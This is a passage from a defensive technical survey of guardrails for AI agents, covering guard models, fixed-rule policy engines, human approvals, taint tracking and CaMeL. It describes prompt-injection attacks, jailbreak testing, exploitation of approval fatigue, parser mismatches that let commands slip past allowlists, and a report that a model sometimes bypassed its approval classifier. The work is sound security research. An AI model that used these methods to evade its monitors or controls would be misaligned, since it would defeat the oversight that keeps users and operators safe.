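If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the chance that both miss is 1 per cent when ρ is zero, 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 10 per cent when ρ is 1. When the chance of compromise is included, the risk with two isolated detectors rises from 1.4 per cent at zero correlation to 5.7 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, which is worse than the 4.9 per cent for two detectors that share a process but miss independently. At a correlation of 1, the second detector helps only when the attacker has compromised the first.

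To find out how correlated real safeguards are, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven of them around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and ran automated attacks seeking answers to 100 harmful requests. Without any safeguard, 74 per cent of the attempts succeeded. A separate guard model reduced this to 3 per cent and one other safeguard to 65 per cent, while the remaining five made no measurable difference. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded against the guard model 19 per cent of the time, so the 3 per cent figure was partly due to the type of attack used.

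They also attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. Excluding the guard model, they found correlations between pairs of safeguards of 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the association came from the requests themselves, some of which are easier to get answered whatever the defence. The correlations are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. They also can't be used as ρ in the formula above, because ρ describes two detectors that see the same prompt, and here each safeguard faced prompts tailored to it.

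When all seven detectors ran together and any one could veto, the combination refused 83 per cent of harmless test prompts. An estimate from their separate results had predicted 60 per cent. Intersection therefore blocks legitimate work, and measuring detectors one at a time can understate how much. The results come from small, old models, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones, but a company can run the same comparison on its own detectors before it pays for another.

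### Measuring the size of a TCB

The usual measure of how much code must be trusted is the number of lines, which has some value because somebody has to read them. The trusted relay in AEGIS is 851 lines long. To see whether outsiders could realistically audit it, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security properties and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. They also compared AEGIS with the nearest comparable gateway using a broader count, which gave 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the other system.

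These counts leave out what the code runs on. AEGIS uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) points out that such an enclave contains an entire Linux kernel, so its TCB runs to millions of lines. Xie and colleagues answer that many users share this base and can audit it once. That is reasonable, but the base still passes the hostile-part test.

Dependencies often outweigh the code a project's developers write. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), a system for protecting small devices, has 4,548 lines written for it and draws on 13,258 lines of base library. Its table openly omits the compiler, the linker and the standard C library, although a fault in any of them could break its guarantees. *safeL4* (2026), which describes a small operating-system kernel, cautions that lines of code do not fully represent its TCB. The measured reduction in a TCB also depends on the unit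 used. In *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022), one design removed 92.9 per cent of the software from the TCB by lines of code, but only 56.4 per cent by the size of the compiled program.

Two other measures describe what an attacker could reach and do. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) counts the connections between untrusted and trusted parts, and defines a program's privileges by the data it can access. Both measures reflect changes that a line count misses. For example, replacing a mail key that can send as any employee with one that can send as a single employee may change no code, but it greatly reduces what someone who steals the key can do. The amount of data each connection can carry matters as well as the number of connections. A hostile assistant can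 do much less with a three-field form than with a block of shared memory.

Line counts are most misleading when a model is in the TCB. The company's orchestrating code might need ten lines to call the guard model, so the count would grow by ten. But the model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a program. Installing a new version of the model could change any of its verdicts without changing a line of code.

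Christodorescu and colleagues compare a model in the trusted computing base (TCB) with the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code. Programmers can build on that feature because it works every time, and few would if it worked only with some probability. The researchers think that provable defences on top of a probabilistic TCB may be impossible. A sensible inventory of the TCB therefore lists models separately from code, and records which decisions each model can change and how often it errs under attack.

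### AgentKernel and Trinity

Two designs from 2026 show how much published lists of trusted components differ. Zou and colleagues' AgentKernel treats the agent and its model as untrusted and puts the controls outside them. The formal list of its trusted computing base (TCB) contains a registry that issues agents' identities, a local kernel, three adapters through which agents reach models, tools and storage, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces limits on programs, and the cryptography. The list includes no language model, but in discussing limitations, Zou and colleagues say that the TCB also contains two classifiers built on language models, and that it is large and has not been minimised.

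The hostile-part test shows why each classifier matters. One judges proposed actions that the fixed rules can't settle, so if hostile, it could approve an action it should refuse. The agent's signed permissions and the operating system's restrictions would still limit the damage. The other classifier flags incoming text that looks suspicious. Later checks use these flags to decide what a tool may do, so a missing flag can make those checks less strict. Zou and colleagues ask whether fixed rules could replace the first classifier altogether. They had not yet fully tested the design's security or speed, so it is unclear how much useful work would be lost.

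Trinity, which Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose for scientific work, excludes models from the start. Its planning model chooses from a finite set of action types, such as retrieving a document or sending an email, and fills in their parameters. Their list of the TCB has five parts:

- a parser for the proposed actions;
- a policy engine that allows or denies them;
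- a component that labels data by sensitivity and checks where it may flow;
- adapters that turn approved actions into real tool calls;
- a log that programs can add to but not alter.

None of the five may depend on a language model. An attacker who fully controls the planning model can still only propose actions, and the policy engine refuses the forbidden ones. Bhattarai and Vu limit this guarantee to tools and data channels that pass through the checks, and they acknowledge that a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful. Their targets, such as blocking fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions, are for a future system, so they don't show that a useful assistant can work within such a fixed set of actions.

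Trinity's list is short partly because it covers only the framework's own software. The update channel, the keys, the operating system and the people who write the policy would all pass the hostile-part test. So would the user, whose confirmation can unlock confidential data after the agent has read something untrusted. The log, which the company managed to remove, is on Trinity's list because the design is also meant to provide a reliable record of what the agent did. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, also includes its log in the TCB.

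A full count for Trinity would therefore be higher than five and closer to the company's eight. Trinity's main advantage over AgentKernel is that all the software on its list is ordinary code. Engineers can read it, test parts of it exhaustively and perhaps prove it correct.

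## What gives the verdict: a model, a person or a fixed rule

Verdicts from ordinary code are the easiest to trust, but code can't settle every question a guardrail framework has to handle. The company's policy engine can check whether an address is on the contact list, but not whether the email is a fraud. The framework therefore also uses verdicts from the employee, who consents to attachments, and from the guard model, which has a veto.

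### What each judge reads and how an attacker can influence it

| | Guard model | Person | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Free text, some of it written by strangers | A request on a screen, perhaps one of many that day | Named fields, such as a recipient's number |
| Puts out | A score or a word, which may change if someone rephrases the text | Yes or no, depending on attention and knowledge | Allow or deny, always the same for the same fields |
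| How an attacker can influence it | By writing text that it misjudges | By misleading the person, or by asking until one request gets through | By finding a harmful action that the rule's authors did not foresee |

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training cannot remove the guard model's weakness. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and an attacker can imitate any marking, so nothing in the stream proves where a passage came from. Some text can therefore always fool a filter that tells commands from data by content alone, including a guard model that reads the same stream as the agent. Database designers solved a similar problem by sending commands and values through separate channels.

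The proof is only a sketch, and it shows that the chance of fooling the filter is above zero, though that chance could be very small. A company choosing between judges needs experiments to find out how large it is.

### Nine defences against the same attacks

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared models and fixed rules on equal terms. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools only read content, such as web pages and email, and the other seven take actions, such as sending a message or changing a machine's setting. In each attack episode, the agent reads something that contains an injected instruction.

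A separate program, the oracle, checks whether any action that ran went beyond what the user had authorised. It takes no input from the defences, so it applies the same standard to all of them. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 attack episodes by hand, and each agreed with at least 96 per cent of the automatic labels for whether the model had proposed the attacker's call.

Four of the defences are fixed-rule monitors of increasing strictness. The simplest permits any call to a tool on a list. The next two also check the details of each call, such as the recipient, and the second of these checks them more carefully. The strictest, *task-bound*, permits only the calls needed for the user's request and stops confidential data from leaving.

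The other defences rely on a model. One adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Another also marks untrusted text so the agent can recognise it. A third combines the marking with a detector, which is the same model prompted as a classifier.

The agents were two small open-weights models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each defence was tested on 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones per model. The table shows the share of attacks that achieved their goal and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

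| Defence | 1.5B: attacks succeeded | 1.5B: tasks completed | 7B: attacks succeeded | 7B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and marking | 42% | 54% | 40% | 100% |
| Marking and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Simple checks on details | 10% | 73% | 21% | 100% |
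| Careful checks on details | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, marking and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64 per cent of episodes and the larger one in 84 per cent. The monitor let the call through in 2 of 156 episodes (1.3 per cent) for the smaller model and 12 of 156 (7.7 per cent) for the larger. All 14 came from one task, in which the agent writes a status report on a pressure reading and the attacker wants the report to be false. The agent was allowed to write that report, so no rule about tools or recipients could have blocked the false version. Each task accounts for 12 of the 156 episodes, so the larger model apparently wrote the false report every time.

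The monitor did not measurably reduce the larger model's completion of legitimate work. It raised the smaller model's completion rate from 50 to 71 per cent, because that model broke the rules unprompted in 40 per cent of ordinary episodes and the monitor stopped it. The detector lowered the smaller model's completion rate, and adding it to the monitor reduced the rate to 44 per cent. Each figure comes from 78 ordinary episodes, so the margins of error for this model are about ten points either way.

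For the larger model, the detector with marking did better than any fixed rule and stopped every attack, including the false report. However, nobody had adjusted the attacks to get past the detector. Attacks adapted to a particular defence have defeated many of the learned filters tested against them.

The task-bound monitor's good result should also be discounted somewhat. Its list of permitted calls for each task was identical to the oracle's list of authorised calls, so it was bound to stop nearly everything the oracle would count as a breach. In a real deployment, that list has to be worked out from each user's request, and Aljumaily and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't help when this requires a language model. Both agents are also far weaker than current frontier models, so the percentages are little evidence of what would happen with those models. The most useful result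 is probably that the remaining attacks were permitted actions with false content.

### How fixed rules fail

A rule gives the same answer every time, including when it is wrong. Aljumaily and colleagues tested how much the quality of the rules matters by collecting 33 variants of forbidden calls that would have had a real effect and running each through the four monitors.

| Monitor | Variants admitted, out of 33 |
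|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on details | 18 |
| Careful checks on details | 6 |
| Task-bound monitor | 1 |

This result comes from running the monitors' actual code, so it doesn't depend on how any model behaves. Simple and careful checks looked equally good in the runs with real models, because the attacks in those runs did not vary the form of the call. In a simulation where the attacker did vary it and had 25 attempts, the simple checks failed in 85 per cent of cases and the careful ones in 31 per cent. A company that tests its rules only with a fixed set of attacks may therefore never notice that the rules are badly written.

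The rest of the evidence on fixed rules is simulated too. The simulation scores harm from 0 to 10 by the tool used: 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email, 9 for changing a machine's setting and 10 for leaking confidential data. If an attacker controls the agent's model completely, the task-bound monitor lets something through in 23 per cent of episodes, but the average harm is only 0.69 and no action scores 8 or more. The actions that get through are again permitted ones with bad content, such as a false report or an allowed email with a fraudulent link, which more checks on the details of a call cannot catch.

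The harm score may be too low here. It depends on the tool, not the content, so every false report counts as 3. In a plant that relies on the pressure reading, a false report could do far more damage than a score of 3 suggests.

Missing rules are a larger problem. Average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each of the monitor's rules had an 80 per cent chance of being present, and to 3.21 when the chance was 60 per cent. The company's policy already lacks a rule for confidential text pasted into a message.

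In the same simulation, every model-based defence fails completely against a persistent attacker, but the simulation assumes that those defences weaken with each attempt. The runs with real models support this only in part. Aljumaily and colleagues used those runs to calculate how often an attacker would succeed given ten independent attempts with the best static attack. Against the warning in the prompt, the attacker would succeed 91 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 85 per cent with the larger. Against marking and the detector, the figures were 38 per cent and zero.

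### People who approve

The employee who consents to attachments can notice things that no rule mentions, if they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of whether people do. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user before it ran most commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

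The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while a classifier that judged the same commands blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The testers were working in the vendor's test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its own classifier. But data from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is stronger evidence. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety,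 but they evidently read a request when it describes a decision worth making.

OpenAI noticed a similar habit among users of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users, annoyed by approval requests, had given standing permission to every command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so this rule permits almost anything and effectively removes the check.

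An attacker can also exploit fatigue deliberately by making the agent ask again and again. Even a tireless reviewer who catches 90 per cent of forbidden requests will let at least one of 25 through with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 per cent. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who does tire, and who catches a forbidden request with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

Here *L* is the average number of legitimate requests per task and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With *L* at 0.6, the reviewer catches 74 per cent of forbidden requests at first and 36 per cent after ten earlier requests. With no monitor in place, an attacker who controlled the agent's model always got a severe action (one scoring 8 or more for harm) past this reviewer.

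An *approval budget* is a fixed rule that limits the damage by allowing a certain number of requests per episode and automatically refusing the rest. The simulated results for a reviewer with no monitor were as follows.

| Approval budget | Episodes with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.5% |
| 8 requests | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| 4 requests | 73.2% | 99.5% |
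| 2 requests | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1 request | 17.3% | 95.4% |

When the task-bound monitor was in place, asking a person about severe actions made no difference, because the monitor had already stopped all of them. It helped more to ask about lesser actions, such as writing a file, whenever the agent had read something from an untrusted source. This reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and the attacker's success rate from 23 to 9 per cent, but required about one request for every two ordinary tasks. The extra requests catch some of the false content that fixed rules let through. They rely on taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows it through later steps.

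These simulations involved no people, and Anthropic's test suggests that the simulated reviewer catches far more forbidden requests than a real one would. If real reviewers start by catching 17 per cent instead of 90, a budget of one request still lets about five forbidden requests in six through. A budget only limits how often an attacker can try. To improve the reviewer's chance of catching each attempt, the company has to make requests rare and easy to judge. The window showing the real recipient and attachment helps with this. The company's policy engine also refuses any consent request after the second in a task.

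### Questions that no short rule can answer

A rule can list forbidden recipients, but nobody can write a short rule that recognises every request for help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the topic of a request is a poor guide. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A ban on growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have stopped both.

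The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how a crude boundary can make a model much less useful for science. Anthropic judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it released it with classifiers that blocked almost all biology. Blocked requests went to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions dropped from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent.

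Over the next few weeks, Anthropic rewrote the principles its classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In tests, the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. It still blocked professional research in virology and toxicology. A short written rule could have imposed the original ban, but the finer distinctions needed a trained model.

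Guardrails block some harmless requests by design. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers, meaning that they block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on how cautious the developer chose to be as well as on how good the classifier is.

The cybersecurity classifiers also cannot tell from the text alone whether breaking into a network is a crime or a routine security test. That depends on who does it and with whose permission, and a guard model has only the user's claims about both. Anthropic blocks such work for general users and, as its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains, offers the same model with looser safeguards to organisations it has vetted. A fixed rule can check whether a customer is on the vetted list.

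Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public figures for a misuse filter. The filter has two stages. The first screens every conversation with a check that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activity as it writes. Suspicious conversations go to the second stage, which combines that check with a separate classifier model. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only passes conversations on to the second.

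On real traffic the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. To test it, people spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets forbidden answers across a whole subject. No attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. An earlier two-stage version had also survived the main test, but experts outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks with much effort and automated tools. So the result means that breaking the system takes a lot of effort, but a universal jailbreak may still exist.

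Other published figures are narrower in scope. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak, the technique that had led the US government to restrict the model, in over 99 per cent of cases. The figure doesn't cover unreported techniques. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers as an extra layer in production, but its jailbreak tests were run without them, so the results don't measure how much protection the classifiers add.

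### Confining a guard model that has to stay

The company needs its guard model to enforce the rule against abusive language and to provide a second check for fraud. Although the company can't make the model's judgement reliable, it can control what the model reads and limit the effect of a wrong or hostile verdict.

The guard model can already only veto. The company now also runs it in its own process, with no tools, network connection or access to keys or files. The process receives a text and returns one of two words. The orchestrating code ignores anything else in the reply, so an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email cannot reach another part of the system through the guard's answer. Limits on text length and running time keep a stranger from occupying the guard with an enormous message.

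A one-word answer doesn't tell an agent why it was refused, which would help it look for an acceptable alternative. Codex's reviewer, a separate model that decides on requests in place of the user, gives its reasons, and Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex then completed the task safely in more than half of cases. The company accepts the drawback of one-word answers because reasons would also help a hijacked agent improve its next attempt.

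Deciding what the guard model should read is harder, and developers disagree about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that took over most approvals from Claude Code's users. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers withhold the results of those calls, such as the text of web pages, because hostile instructions usually enter through them. They also withhold the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.

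The classifier often doesn't need this material. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the call itself looks wrong whatever prompted it. But without the material, the classifier cannot trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

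Anthropic tried other arrangements before settling on this one. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. A version that was given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes-or-no verdict and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged.

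| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

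According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer gets more to read, including tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks. This access should help it judge where something came from, but also exposes it to hostile text. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of cases in which the agent overstepped and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections in three attack categories. Red-teamers still misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

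One outside test covered both products, but it can't show which design is better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the classifier, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models without the classifier, so most of the difference comes from the agents' own models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer reduced successful attacks from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, even though it reads tool results.

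For misuse filters, more context can be the safer choice. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that judged the user's prompt and the model's answer separately with one that judged each answer together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the separate checks and 2 in 226,000 on the combined one, about half the rate, though two cases are limited evidence. Misuse filters differ from Claude Code's classifier because the suspected attacker is the user. A coding agent's classifier can treat the user's instructions as a statement of what is allowed, but has to treat text from strangers as untrusted. A misuse filter has to check what the user is asking for, and an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as a reply to a particular question.

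Both coding agents also limit retries after a refusal. Claude Code hands over to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits work like an approval budget with a model as the reviewer, and they have the same weakness. If a classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent with three attempts has a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic limits probing of its misuse filters differently, by charging for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks.

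Both classifiers have more power than the company's guard model in one respect. They stand in for the user, so they can approve an action that would otherwise have waited for a person. This puts them in the TCB by the hostile-part test. Claude Code's classifier is supposed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but it still has to recognise them. Codex better limits the damage from a wrong approval, because most of its actions run in a sandbox and the reviewer cannot widen the sandbox's standing limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 needed a review, and the reviewer refused 7 of those.

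The agent itself may also work against its guard. In tests before the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model could still sometimes bypass approvals and Claude Code's classifier.

For outgoing mail, the company follows Claude Code's approach. Its guard model reads the employee's request and the form that the assistant fills in, but never the supplier's email. Most of the form is numbers, which the policy engine checks. The message body is still free text, and an assistant hijacked by a stranger's email can write what the attacker wants there. The attacker can therefore still influence the guard model through the one part of the form where the company needs its judgement.

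## Inside a fixed policy check for agents

The company's policy engine never reads the body of a message, so nothing a stranger writes there can directly influence its decisions. To get a wrong decision, an attacker has to find a mistake in the rules or in the facts the engine receives.

### Five steps and a short policy

When the assistant proposes a tool call, the check goes through five steps.

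1. *Intercept.* The orchestrating code holds the call before it has any effect.
2. *Standardise.* The code turns each argument into one standard form, such as a record number.
3. *Look up.* It collects the facts that the rules need, such as the file's label, the employee's consent and the origin of the data.
4. *Evaluate.* The policy engine applies the rules to these facts.
5. *Act and record.* The enforcement point sends or drops the message, and the log stores the verdict.

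The company's four mail rules fit in a few lines:

```
when the assistant proposes send_email(recipient, file, text):

  if recipient is not in the address book:        DENY
  if a file is attached but has no record:        DENY

  if recipient is a colleague:                    ALLOW  (rule 1)
  if recipient is not a known contact:            DENY   (rule 2)
  if the file's label is "confidential":          DENY   (rule 4)
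  if a file is attached and the employee has not
     approved this recipient, file and text:      ASK    (rule 3)
  otherwise:                                      ALLOW

for any other attempt to send mail:               DENY
```

ASK opens the consent window, at most twice per task. Rule 4 comes before rule 3 so that a tired employee cannot approve a confidential file. The guard model can still block a message that these rules allow.

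Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the supplier the delivery schedule. The assistant fills in recipient 212, file 8841 and a short text. The orchestrating code finds that 212 is an outsider on the contact list and that 8841 has no confidential label. Rules 2 and 4 therefore don't stop the message, but the employee hasn't consented yet, so the engine returns ASK. The employee approves, and the engine runs the rules again and returns ALLOW. The enforcement point then sends the email.

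Now suppose the supplier's email contains the intruder's hidden request for the customer list. The hijacked assistant proposes sending file 3307 to recipient 212. The recipient passes as before, but file 3307 is confidential, so the engine returns DENY. The enforcement point drops the message, and the assistant gets the standard refusal. The engine's decision doesn't depend on detecting the hidden request or the hijacking.

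### When two programs read the same text differently

The form uses record numbers because names are ambiguous. A shortcut in a public folder may lead to a file in a confidential one. An engine that compares text checks the public path, but the operating system opens the confidential file. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes this mismatch in a test system, where the guard checks the path in the call and the sandbox checks the location it leads to. The sandbox provides a second check on files but not on web requests, because the program around the agent sends approved requests itself.

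The problem is harder for coding agents because they propose commands for a shell, a program that interprets typed commands, and the same command can be written in many ways. *ParseGap* (2026) compared what coding agents authorise with what the shell then executes. Actions that broke the policy got through in all 16 combinations of agent and model. The operator had set restrictions in 14 of them, and the other two involved a product with permissive defaults.

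The remedy in *ParseGap* is to execute exactly the representation that the policy checked, so that no second program reinterprets the text. Accurate parsing was not enough for an early prototype of this defence, which still allowed 32 of 55 attacks of one type because it had no description of what each program's options do. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) draws a similar lesson from three ways around a list of permitted commands. The check has to read a command as the shell will and refuse any command it can't parse. A longer list of forbidden text would not have fixed the three bypasses.

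The company's form avoids this problem, but the code that acts on the verdict can still have bugs. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) warns that such code may forward a denied call, block an allowed one or record nothing. Tests should check which messages are actually sent as well as the engine's verdicts.

### When the facts change after the check

A correct check can also go out of date before the agent acts, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this flaw in tasks from *AgentDojo*, a test set with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security cases. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and don't involve prompt injection. In 56 of these, a later call relies on something an earlier call read. These 56 are only potential vulnerabilities, because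 an attacker would also need a way to change the data between the two calls.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls found 25 per cent of them in the reference solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. Fusing two calls into one operation worked best. It cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, though that is still plenty of time for a waiting program to exploit.

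The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies browser agents that choose a button on a page that changes before they click. It found this flaw in ten open-source browser agents, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

The company's longest gap is the consent window, which may stay open for hours while a colleague edits the file. The enforcement point therefore copies the file when the check begins, and both shows the employee and sends that copy. The engine also runs the rules again just before sending, in case someone has added a confidential label or removed the contact.

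### Permission for one task

The four rules let the assistant send any unlabelled file to any known contact, whatever the employee asked for. A *capability* is a narrower permission that its holder cannot forge or widen. When the employee opens the supplier's email and presses "reply", the framework could issue a capability to send one message to recipient 212 during this task. Chinaei's monitor ties each session to a fixed token of this kind, which lists the tools the agent may use and the limits on them.

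This capability stops a hijacked assistant from sending a price list to some other contact. It doesn't help against the intruder in the supplier's mailbox, because recipient 212 is the intruder. The company could add the file to the capability, but only if the employee picks it. If the assistant's model picks the file, a hidden instruction can influence the choice.

### Following private data

The customer list could also leave without an attachment, if the assistant reads it and pastes the names into the message. The company closes this gap with an *information-flow rule*, which says that private data may not reach an outside recipient in any form. The framework enforces the rule through taint tracking. It needs two marks, "untrusted" for material from strangers and "secret" for confidential material. Anything made from several pieces of data gets all their marks. The new line goes after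 rule 4, where only messages to outsiders arrive:

```
  if the file or text carries the mark "secret":  DENY   (rule 6)
```

(Rule 5 is the ban on abusive language, which only the guard model can enforce.)

Marks are hard to carry accurately through a language model because nobody can tell which parts of the model's input influenced a given sentence. The framework therefore has to mark as confidential everything the model writes after it reads a confidential file. After an assistant looks up one confidential price, it can't write to any supplier for the rest of the task.

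Marking smaller pieces of data avoids some of these refusals. Chinaei's system marks each field of a record separately, so a contact's name can be marked as trusted and an email address from an outsider as untrusted. It also keeps the marks when a tool reformats the text. Rule 6 holds only if the code that does this works correctly, so the company's list of trusted parts grows from eight to nine.

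### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted data altogether. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it extends his own 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and returns only values in a format that the program specifies. For the supplier's email, the program might be:

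```
mail   = read_email(selected)
wanted = quarantined_model("Which document does the sender want?", mail)
file   = find_file(wanted)
send_email(recipient = mail.sender, file = file, text = "As requested.")
```

The intruder's hidden passage reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add another email to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the message was opened. But it can make the quarantined model answer "customer list", and Willison's original design had no defence against that.

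CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program and calls the tools, provides this defence. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's policies as small Python functions that run at each tool call, examine the arguments and their tags, and allow or deny the call. The customer list's tag allows only staff to read it, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

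Google DeepMind reported that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported a much lower completion rate after running an adapted version of the released code on the full test set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with two newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policies switched off, the models completed 32 and 34 of 48 attempts, and five of about 620 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but each model completed only 18 attempts. The margin of error is about 27 points either way, but completion fell for both models. Most of the drop apparently comes from the data rules, while planning in advance causes fairly little of it. Planning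 also provides much of the protection, because about two-thirds of the banking attacks needed a tool call that the plan would never contain.

### Repairs and extensions to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. If a secret causes the program to leave a value unchanged, the value can reveal the secret without carrying a mark. The code that retries after a failure also leaks, because it runs outside the tracker. Each retry can reveal one bit, and enough retries reveal the whole secret.

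The proposed alternative is a small programming language that marks every value, with computer-checked proofs that the marks are complete. An agent written in it practises on simulated tools until its program works, then runs the program on the real ones. Using GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 attempts with the rules always on. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

The agent achieves this partly through *endorsement*, which lets the planning model declare in advance that a sensitive call may use a particular piece of untrusted data. Without it, a strict rule would forbid a payment to a friend whose bank details are on a website, even if the user asked for it. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, one model's score fell from 36 to 30. But a model that can waive a rule is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for that rule. The planning model is at least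 hard to corrupt, because it makes its endorsements before reading any outside data.

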